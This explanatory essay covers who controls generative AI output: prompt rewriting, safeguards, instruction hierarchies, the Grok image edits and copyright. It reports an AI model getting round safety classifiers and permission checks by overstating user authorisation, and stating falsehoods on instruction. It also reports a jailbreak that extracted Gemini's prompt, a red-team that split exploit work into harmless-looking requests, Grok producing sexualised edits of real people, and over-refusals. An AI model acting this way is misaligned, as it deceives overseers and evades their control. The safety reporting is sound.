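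OpenAI had tested rewriters that followed its guidelines more closely than the one it launched, which scored 64.0 on an internal scale. Scores on this scale are meaningful only relative to each other. A second round of rewriting by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3, and a specially trained smaller model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI left out the second round because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. Some of the rewriter's mistakes therefore resulted from these trade-offs, as with small filters.

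There is some evidence that rewriting makes prompts safer. In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis, Pladet (2024) gave DALL-E 3 violent and sexual prompts in English and Dutch. An automatic text-scoring tool often rated the rewritten prompts as less unsafe than the originals, except for violent prompts in Dutch. However, the tool scored only the prompts' text, not the images. Harmless detail may lower a prompt's score without changing the violent act it describes, and Pladet also added detail to get blocked prompts past the filters.

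### The prompts that no longer reach the model

Let P be the set of prompts that users may write, up to some maximum length, and let R be a fixed rewriter that turns each prompt x into another prompt in P, called R(x). The model now receives only the prompts in R(P), the set of all rewritten prompts, and

R(P) ⊆ P

If the rewriter R turns two different prompts into the same text, the set of rewritten prompts R(P) is smaller than the set of original prompts P, so at least one prompt can no longer reach the model. Practical rewriters do this often, usually for good reason. For example, a misspelled request and the correctly spelled version should lead to the same picture.

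For any output y, it follows that

max p(y | R(x)) ≤ max p(y | x)

where both maxima run over all x in P. The left side can only choose from prompts in R(P), and the right side can choose from all of P. Someone who already knows the best prompt for an output therefore can't gain from the rewriter, and loses if the rewriter replaces that prompt with a worse one. Choosing between several rewritten versions at random doesn't help either. The chance of y is then an average over those versions, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

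Most users don't know the best prompt. If a share w(x) of users writes prompt x, rewriting changes their average chance of getting y from Σ w(x) p(y | x) to Σ w(x) p(y | R(x)), which can be larger. In the toy system, suppose the platform turns every prompt into prompt 2. The shares of users in this table are invented:

| User's prompt | Share of users | Chance of C, before | Chance of C, after | Chance of D, before | Chance of D, after |
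|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 90% | 0.99% | 4.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Prompt 2 | 8% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prompt 3 | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average | | 2.5% | 4.9% | 0.42% | 0.1% |

The rewriter roughly doubles the average chance of C, which users want, and cuts the average chance of D, which the platform forbids, to about a quarter. The platform would have good reason to be pleased with these averages. The rewriter has a small safety drawback, because it makes D ten times more likely for people who write prompt 1.

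When the platform silently changes prompt 3 to prompt 2, users get the same results as if a filter had blocked prompt 3 and they had switched to prompt 2. They need about 20 tries for C instead of 1.7, and 1,000 for D instead of 5, or 20,000 with the output filter added. Unlike blocked users, they don't know to try something else, and may conclude that the model hardly ever makes C.

The argument holds only if users can type anything the rewriter can write. If an app limits people to 100 characters but its rewriter produces 80 words, rewriting can let them get new outputs. The argument also covers only which prompts exist, and people may be unable to find or write them. For example, DALL-E 3's rewriter translated other languages into English, which could help someone who would struggle to write a detailed English prompt.

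A rewriter could avoid nearly all of the loss by leaving unchanged any text that follows an agreed phrase. OpenAI's documentation suggested such a phrase for DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 often rewrote the text anyway.

### An experiment in copying pictures

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports a December 2023 experiment on how prompt rewriting affected people who knew exactly what they wanted. Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures, which included graphic designs, business images and photographs of buildings, and had 25 minutes to reproduce it, writing at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The analysis covers 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people.

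The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems:

- DALL-E 2, the older model.
- DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting by GPT-4 (the "revised" group).
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to use the prompt as written (the "verbatim" group).

Participants didn't know which system they were using or that it might change their prompts. The systems didn't retain earlier prompts, so each prompt had to contain the whole description.

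The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it, turning each picture and the target into vectors with a neural network called CLIP, and averaging the cosine similarities between the pictures and the target. The verbatim group scored 0.0164 higher than the DALL-E 2 group (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). The verbatim group's prompts were also 24% longer, and they built on the previous prompt more often.

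Some of this gain came from the better model and some from the way people had adapted their prompts to it. The researchers separated the two by replaying prompts. They ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on both models, did the same with the prompts written for DALL-E 3, and generated new pictures for all four combinations. If Q(m, w) is the average score when model m draws prompts that people wrote for model w, then

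Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

Changing the model while keeping the prompts the same accounted for 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and changing only the prompts accounted for 0.0079, or 48%. DreamSim, a second similarity measure, gave a similar split of 54% and 45%. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the longer descriptions seem to have helped only when the model could follow them.

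The revised group scored just 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group. Silent rewriting had therefore removed

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 58%

of the improvement. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

### How much weight the 58% can bear

The study gives a 95% interval of 40% to 76% for the loss, which looks too narrow. The gain of 0.0069 has a p-value of 0.042, so its 95% interval should run from about 0.0003 to 0.0135. Even if the 0.0164 were exact, the loss could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. Rewriting probably did harm in this task, but how much is quite uncertain.

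The effect of rewriting was also small in absolute terms. DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 was 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by about 0.11. Scores vary far more than that between different people's pictures.

However, the experiment may understate the harm rewriting does, because it compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting rather than with none. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in the verbatim group. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between the original and final prompts was 77 in the verbatim group and 44 in the revised group.

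The researchers didn't replay the revised group's prompts, so it's unclear how the harm arose. GPT-4 may have made good prompts worse. Hidden rewriting may also have made it harder for participants to learn, because someone who changed one word couldn't know whether that word or GPT-4's additions had changed the picture. Showing participants the rewritten text might have helped them learn, but no group in the study saw it.

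These results look very different from the Drawbench scores, where rewriting helped the same model. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The Drawbench judge was told to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention, so a few extra birds in the sky didn't lower the score, while in the copying task every extra bird made the picture less like the target. As with the copying tests by Vafa and colleagues, the result applies mainly to people who need one particular picture.

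Both studies used models from 2023. Current language models follow instructions better and may leave a precise prompt unchanged more often, but neither study tested this.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chat app began generating images of people, using the Imagen 2 model. Users soon shared historically implausible images of people. The Verge showed results for "a German soldier from 1943" that appeared to include a Black man and an Asian woman. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

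The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. His post doesn't mention prompt rewriting, and AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the post a "partial explanation".

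The claim about rewriting came from outside Google. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated as fact that Gemini had rewritten users' prompts to make its images more diverse, and attributed both the refusals and the ahistorical pictures to this. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports more direct evidence. Two weeks earlier, Peter Gostev, whom it describes as an AI expert, had published a jailbreak that made Gemini show the text it submitted for image generation. He observed that the modified prompts mentioned different ethnicities.

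Prompt rewriting is the most likely explanation for the historical pictures. Gostev published his observation before the public controversy, and it fits what OpenAI had already documented for DALL-E 3, though a chat model asked to reveal hidden text sometimes invents it. Google's word "tuned" could refer to rewriting, since OpenAI used the same word for changing the instructions behind ChatGPT's rewriting, but it can also mean further training of the model. The refusals are harder to explain by rewriting, because adding an ethnicity to a prompt doesn't by itself make a system refuse.

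If Gemini did work like this, a reasonable rule could still fail. A rewriter that checks for a stated ethnicity would find none in "a German soldier from 1943" and treat the soldier's ethnicity as unspecified, although the country and year already narrow it considerably. Imagen 2 may well have been able to draw a plausible soldier from the user's original prompt.

### Seeing the new prompt or switching the rewriter off

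App builders can see the rewritten prompt at OpenAI, switch off the rewriter at Google and bypass it at xAI. These options don't help the person typing the prompt unless the app builder displays the rewritten text or adds a button to skip the rewriter. Users of a chat product can ask it to use their exact words, but the copying experiment shows that this may not work.

In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) argues that platforms should disclose when they rewrite prompts to moderate content. He also argues that they should use hidden methods sparingly and give independent researchers access to data. He compares undisclosed rewriting to shadow bans, in which a social network lets people post but hides their posts from others.

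His concern about research is well founded. He had earlier found that DALL-E 2 would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women, and used the contrast to study how training data and company rules shape the images. When a platform rewrites prompts without showing the changes, outsiders can't tell whether such a contrast comes from the image model or from a change to one of the prompts.

Secrecy is useful, as Salvaggio acknowledges, because people can't easily work around rewriting they don't know about. But this justifies hiding only the changes that enforce rules, not changes such as adding sunlight to a field or a scarf to an otter. The secrecy also may not last. The instructions that governed DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT had leaked by the end of October 2023, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* described them.

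Rewriting prompts is easier to justify than hiding the rewrites. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* criticizes earlier systems for forcing users to learn prompt engineering, and the steerability gap suggests that many people never learn it well. A person with a vague idea can get a better picture from a rewriter with no extra effort. But the same page promises images that "exactly adhere to the text you provide", which is hard to guarantee once another model has changed the text.

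A platform could offer the rewritten prompt as a suggestion and keep the original available. In the blind-rewriting test by Vafa and colleagues, picking from automatic variations worked well, which supports this approach. Users would also lose nothing under the set argument, because every prompt in P could still reach the model. This would add a step for people who just want a quick picture, but a platform could avoid that by leaving rewriting on by default, showing the new text and adding an off switch.

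## Who controls the output: model, platform or user

People who argue about who controls a model's output often mean different things by control. A party may control the range, by deciding which outputs users can get at all; the odds, by making some of those outputs more likely than others; or the choice, by picking a particular output and getting it.

### A test for each power

Each test changes what one party does, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. The probability of output y is q(y | m, s, u), where m stands for the model's weights, s for the platform's settings and u for what the user types.

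The range is the set of all reachable outputs. A party has power over the range if changing its behaviour would add outputs to this set or remove them. The user of a hosted model has no such power, because the set already includes the outputs of every permitted prompt.

Control over the probability of an output is easier to test. A party has this control if its changes make some kind of output more or less likely, which is true of nearly everyone involved.

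A party has choice over the output if changing only what that party wants changes the output to match. Affecting the output isn't enough, because someone who adds a stray comma to a prompt may get a different picture without having chosen it.

Suppose a user of the toy system is equally likely to want A, B or C, and makes one try. If they know all three prompts and use the best one for the output they want, they succeed with probability (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60)/3 = 0.75. If the platform silently replaces every prompt with prompt 2, they succeed with probability (0.20 + 0.75 + 0.049)/3, or about a third. No single prompt could do better than a third, because its probabilities for A, B and C can't add up to more than 1. All three outputs are still possible, but the user's words no longer affect which one appears.

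Even when a rewriter stops users from controlling the picture through their wording, they can still generate several pictures and keep the right one. With four tries at prompt 2, the success rate rises to about 59%.

Switching off safeguards one at a time can understate their effect when they block the same pictures. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the check on prompts and the check on finished pictures would both have caught the same 469 forbidden pictures (529 + 598 − 658). Switching off either check alone would have released none of them. Both checks belong to the platform, so a test of the platform's power has to switch off both at once.

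### A painter, an agent and a client

Suppose a client wants a portrait of her daughter on a horse and must order it through the painter's agent. The agent can edit or refuse the request, and the painter sees only what he passes on. He removes the name of the riding school and adds "at sunset" because sunset paintings sell well. The painter is bad at painting hands, so she hides the daughter's hands behind the horse's neck.

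A different painter might show the hands. A different agent would leave out the sunset and accept some briefs that this one refuses. The client can choose the animal, since she would get a donkey if she asked for one instead, but she can't choose the light as long as the agent insists on sunset. If he adds sunset only when the brief doesn't mention the light, she could get noon by asking for it, but she would have to know to ask.

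Different parties can choose different features of a single picture. A painter chooses the shape of her clouds, since she would have painted other clouds if she had wanted them. In a generated picture, the clouds depend on the weights, the prompt and the random starting noise. If the user didn't mention clouds and the platform has no rule about them, nobody chose their shape in the ordinary sense.

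The comparison with a painter also starts to fail here, because a generator that draws one picture and stops cannot look at the result and start again if it is unsatisfactory, as a painter can.

### Constraint or control

In control theory, a controller compares a result with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. By that standard, a model that answers one prompt and stops constrains the output but doesn't control it. Its weights do much to determine which outputs are possible and how likely each one is, but the developer set those weights in training. The choice test can't be applied to the model, because the model has no wish that could vary while its weights stay the same.

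Who controls the output is harder to settle with an agent, a model that acts in many steps and can see the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that it monitored. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal.

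If that reading is right, the user set the goal and the model chose the means, including some the user hadn't approved, so the model did more than constrain the user. But a thermostat also controls a temperature that someone else has set, so this kind of control is weak evidence of who should answer for the result. It does mean that an agent's user has less choice over the steps than over the goal, and may learn about the steps only afterwards.

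### One set of weights, two products

Real cases rarely show the effect of safeguards alone, because companies tend to change the model and its safeguards together. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are an exception because they have identical weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model "with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is open only to vetted organisations, all of them in the United States so far.

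When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The user still gets an answer, but from a different learned distribution. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The filters fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on them, and Anthropic published no separate figures for Fable. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit, a program that uses a security flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser. Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131. For this kind of output, the safeguards probably keep the public from reaching close to half of what the weights can do, or more.

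The weights are the same and the user's request can be the same, so the platform's settings account for the whole difference. But those settings can only withhold what training has put into the model. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the access programme for life scientists, so it doesn't set the terms entirely by itself. That programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, and a separate one will cover cybersecurity, so two people with access to Mythos may be able to reach different things.

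The effect on ordinary work is smaller. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, because weaker models completed the tasks that the filters flagged. It gives no margin of error for this benchmark, so part of the five-point gap could be due to chance.

A platform can also change what users can reach without releasing a new model. Anthropic has updated the biology filters on Fable 5, which now fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than they did at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company made the filters strict at first because the abilities that could help a researcher develop a treatment could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

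### The same model with and without a system prompt

The system card contains a second clean comparison, which shows how a system prompt changes the odds that a model answers or refuses. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to its models, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the prompt that its chat site, claude.ai, uses. Both runs left out the filters that Anthropic applies in production. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

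| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Wrong refusals, no system prompt | Wrong refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt on claude.ai, which users normally don't see, made harmful answers from Fable 5.1 about eleven times rarer. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than the other three models tested, but on claude.ai it practically tied with Fable 5 for the fewest. The same kind of intervention had a much larger effect on one model than on another, so it makes little sense to divide the improvement into a share due to the model and a share due to the prompt.

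Not all of the lost answers were bad. Without a system prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counts many as harmful even when they discourage drug use. A health worker might judge them differently, but on claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt determines how likely users are to get one.

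An app builder who uses the API starts without that prompt and writes their own. The same weights can therefore behave quite differently in two apps, and a user who compares them may mistakenly attribute the difference to the model.

### OpenAI's order of authority

The parties' instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for such conflicts. The October 2025 version sets out five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Developer" in the Spec means what this table calls an app builder.

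| Level | Who supplies the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Root rules and other OpenAI system messages |
| Developer | The app builder, with some defaults from OpenAI | Anything above; app builders can also replace the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | Anything above; users can also replace the defaults explicitly |
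| Guideline | OpenAI | Anyone, even by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default that only an explicit instruction can change. Neither the user nor the app builder can change the rules against helping someone make a bomb. Text in a quoted document or web page has no authority by default, even if it is phrased as a command.

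OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026 but no change to this order since September 2025, when the company separated Root from System.

The Spec gives users and app builders considerable influence over odds and choice, but reserves certain prohibitions for OpenAI. Writing down a prohibition doesn't remove any outputs from the range. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but this kind of training mostly makes outputs rarer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. It adds that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Users can therefore learn from the Spec which instruction should take priority, but not whether a filter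 will block their request first.

The ranking is also mostly hidden. Users may not know that a developer or system message exists, and app builders may not know about OpenAI's system messages. OpenAI gives app builders broad freedom on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose customers to competitors. This is plausible for restrictions customers notice, but less convincing when they can't tell whether a poor answer was caused by the app builder's hidden instructions, OpenAI's rules or the model's limits.

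Hidden instructions can affect honesty too. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than the company's other recent models to follow system-prompt instructions to state falsehoods. OpenAI promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages app builders to do the same but doesn't require it.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that an earlier version of the spec let whoever is at the platform level change the other rules. The separate Root level partly addresses this, because OpenAI's own system messages can't override Root rules in a conversation. But OpenAI still writes those rules and can publish new ones, so the order of authority limits the company less than it limits the parties to a conversation.

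Platforms also decide which controls their customers have. Since 1 September, new Anthropic API accounts have been unable to edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. Anthropic made the change to stop competitors from copying its models' abilities, and expects it to affect a small number of legitimate customers when it extends the rule to all accounts.

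### Grok's edits of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or undress them. Grok often complied and posted the edited picture in the same public thread. Some of the pictures showed children. The users chose the person, the photograph and the change, while the people in the photographs had no control over the output and could only complain afterwards.

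On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures as before. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised edits of photographs of themselves and their colleagues, so some of these outputs had become harder to get but were still available.

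Regulators mostly acted against the companies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. On 26 January, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The EU has since added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to its AI Act. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's duties for deployers of AI systems do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Act is therefore better suited to changing what companies offer than to punishing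 the person who typed the request, though other laws may still apply to that person.

### The person who asked and the company that could have refused

In early January, Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treats Grok as a tool, like a camera or a photo editor, and puts responsibility on the user who intended the result. That is a fair description of the user's part in many of the pictures, since asking a chatbot to undress a stranger is a deliberate act.

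But Grok's operators, unlike a camera maker, received each request in plain language before the picture existed. The same few kinds of request kept recurring, so one change of settings could affect them all, while punishing users means finding and pursuing them one by one. Grok also published the results. Under the counterfactual test, both the user and the platform made the difference, because a given picture would not have existed if the user hadn't asked for it or if the platform had refused. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

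It isn't enough, though, that the platform could have refused, since a platform could refuse everything. It must also have been able to recognise the problem without unreasonably restricting other users. Consent isn't visible in a photograph, so a rule against putting real people in revealing clothing also stops a swimwear model from editing her own pictures. That restriction seems minor if the rule covers only strangers' photographs in a public thread, but it would be more serious if the rule covered all edits of real people.

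Users gain more control over the output when they hide their purpose from the platform. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as a repair for a flaw and a test of that repair. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, and in each of them a second, less capable model supplied the critical step. Fable never received the target or the overall plan. Refusing every such request would have meant refusing ordinary security work, and most people would blame the person who assembled the pieces. The platform still has some control in such cases, because Anthropic could look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests.

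The platform's share of control over the output grows when it adds something the user didn't request. People who asked Gemini for a German soldier from 1943 chose the subject and the year, but not the implausible mix of ethnicities. As long as they couldn't see what the platform had added, they had no particular reason to prompt against it. Blaming their prompts for the mix would be unfair, even though a different prompt would have produced a different picture.

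The table gives the main levers by party. Regulators appear too, since they can change what a platform offers without touching the model.

| Party | Lever | Power | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and weights | Range and odds | The outputs, and whatever the developer publishes |
| Platform | Filters, access programmes, switching to another model | Range in practice, and odds | Refusals, but often not the reason or the layer |
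| Platform | System prompt and rewriter | Odds; can take away the user's choice by wording | Usually nothing |
| App builder | Developer instructions and API settings | Odds; can narrow the range within the app | Usually nothing |
| User | Prompt and reference images | Odds, and choice where the output follows the request | Their own input, but not always what reaches the model |
| User | Trying again, selecting and combining outputs | Choice among what appears | Everything they select from |
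| Model acting as an agent | Intermediate steps towards a goal | Choice of means | The result, and sometimes a record of the steps |
| Regulator | Bans, investigations and blocking orders | Range, through the platform | The law, but seldom its effect on one request |

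## How copyright law judges control by prompting

Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work. When a generative model produces a work, courts and copyright offices have to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt is its author. If the output copies someone else's work, courts also have to decide who is liable. Both decisions depend partly on what the user controlled, but a different kind of control matters for each.

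### The US Copyright Office's argument

The agency that registers copyrights in the United States set out its view of authorship in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. The argument has four premises:

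1. Only a human can be an author. American courts have rejected claims to copyright in a monkey's photographs and in a text supposedly written by spiritual beings.
2. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, but they may not copy a particular painting of one.
3. The author is the person who turns the idea into a fixed expression. An author can hand over the execution only if what remains to be done is mechanical.
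4. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system largely determines how the output expresses them.

Two older American cases show when someone who delegates the making of a work can be its author. One court accepted that a man who gave a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only had to follow the directions. Another held that a woman who told programmers what her company needed was not an author of the software they wrote.

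The rule that authors must be human looks secure for now. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its creator, and every court that heard the case rejected his claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026). But The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the case leaves open how much a human has to contribute, because Thaler said the machine had worked on its own.

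Most of the remaining dispute is about whether the system determines the expression. This is a factual question about how generators work, and the Copyright Office says its conclusion could change if users gain more control.

### A cat with a human hand

To support the claim, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, light, focus and setting. The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt asked for, and a human hand held the newspaper. The prompt didn't give the cat's breed, size or pose, so the system filled them in. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

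The missing wood is good evidence that the user lacked control, because the prompt asked for it. The unspecified breed is weaker evidence, since a user who wanted a Siamese could probably have got one by asking. It still counts against this user's authorship, because copyright covers only what an author actually contributed. A longer prompt would narrow the gap between what the user specified and what the image shows, although the copying tests described earlier suggest that people have trouble closing it.

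The difference between the two cats proves less than it seems to, because a user who fixes the seed can get nearly the same picture every time without gaining any more say over what the cat looks like. The Office writes that the issue is the degree of control, not whether the outcome is predictable. Its example is Jackson Pollock, who couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land but chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body.

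### Repeating, revising and choosing

Many users write dozens or hundreds of prompts before they are satisfied. The U.S. Copyright Office gives this effort no weight, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. It also compares submitting a revised prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over them.

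The comparison fits someone who keeps submitting the same prompt, but revising the prompt also changes the odds. In the toy system, going from prompt 1 to prompt 3 raises the chance of C from about 1% to 60%. Luck still explains much of what people gain in practice. In the tests by Vafa and colleagues, rewriting prompts without looking at the goal produced about half the improvement that participants made.

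Some commenters argued that users become authors by adopting an output they like. In 1951, an American appeals court had suggested that an engraver who accidentally changed his engraving when startled by thunder could adopt the change and claim copyright in it. But that engraver was already making the engraving himself. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared the user in his comments to the Copyright Office to someone who walks into a gallery hoping to find a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one, but hasn't painted it.

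That answer is persuasive when a user generates a batch of pictures and picks one, but less so when the user's successive requests have changed which pictures there are to choose from. The Office treats these two users alike, which is probably the weakest part of its argument.

### When the system rewrites the prompt

The Office considers users' lack of control even clearer when a system rewrites prompts internally, because the rewriting "recasts the human contribution", however detailed, into a different form. It cites ChatGPT and DALL-E 3 as an example, and thinks more automatic rewriting could reduce users' control further.

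DALL-E 3's rewriter made pictures match short requests more often, so a user could get closer to their idea while contributing a smaller share of the expression. The Copyright Office's position is still coherent, because authorship depends on who determined the expression, not on whether the user likes it. But a detailed prompt would be better evidence of authorship when it goes straight to the model than when the user types it into a chat product that rewrites it. Users who never see the rewritten text would also struggle to show which of their details survived.

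### Contributions that do count

Users can hold copyright in the parts of a work that they made or arranged themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The US Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. It also registered a comic book for its human-written text and for the selection and arrangement of its words and pictures, but not for the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney made.

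Midjourney's editing tool lets users mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that region, for example to replace a trail with a stream. The Office says such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, but whether the result is original enough for copyright depends on the case. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* reports that the creator of Invoke, an image tool, obtained copyright for an AI-generated image in 2025 because it contained sufficient human authorship.

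### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney in 2022, won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He applied to register it as its sole author and didn't mention AI, but the Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the plaintiff says he made his image. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. He declined, so it refused the whole application. The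 Office says it has registered thousands of other works made with AI.

Allen saw at least 2,496 pictures (624 × 4), which allows a rough estimate of how much selection alone can achieve. Suppose someone wants a picture with 11 particular features, each of which appears half the time, independently of the others. On average, one picture in 2¹¹, or 2,048, would have them all, and a person looking through 2,496 would have about a 70% chance of finding one. So someone with no skill at prompting could control about 11 yes-or-no features by selection. That influences the result, but a detailed opera scene has far more than 11 such features. Whether Allen controlled more than this depends on how his prompts affected the pictures.

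Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. According to Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports that Allen also accuses the Copyright Office of a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The government replies that Allen gave ideas to a system that made its own expressive choices.

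The 1884 case partly supports Allen. It shows that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship, but the photographer in that case had arranged the draperies his camera recorded. When a user prompts for draperies, the generator determines how they look. Allen's complaint about consistency is stronger. A landscape photographer doesn't decide the position of every leaf, so the Office can't fairly expect a user to decide every brushstroke. A fairer test would be whether the choices Allen made are visible in the picture.

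Nobody can check that, because Allen refused to give the Office his prompts. He described only the kinds of things they covered, such as tone, colour and composition. The government says the court may consider only the record the Office had, and should defer to the Office's findings if substantial evidence supports them. A ruling for the Office on those grounds would be weak evidence that no prompt, however detailed, can be enough.

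Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the government did the same in January 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that both sides have finished their written arguments, and *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending.

### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user as the author of a picture made with Stable Diffusion. The case, *Li v. Liu*, concerned the picture's attribution and online distribution. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court started from the premise that copyright requires a human author. The court held that choosing more than 150 prompts and then making adjustments showed the user's "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

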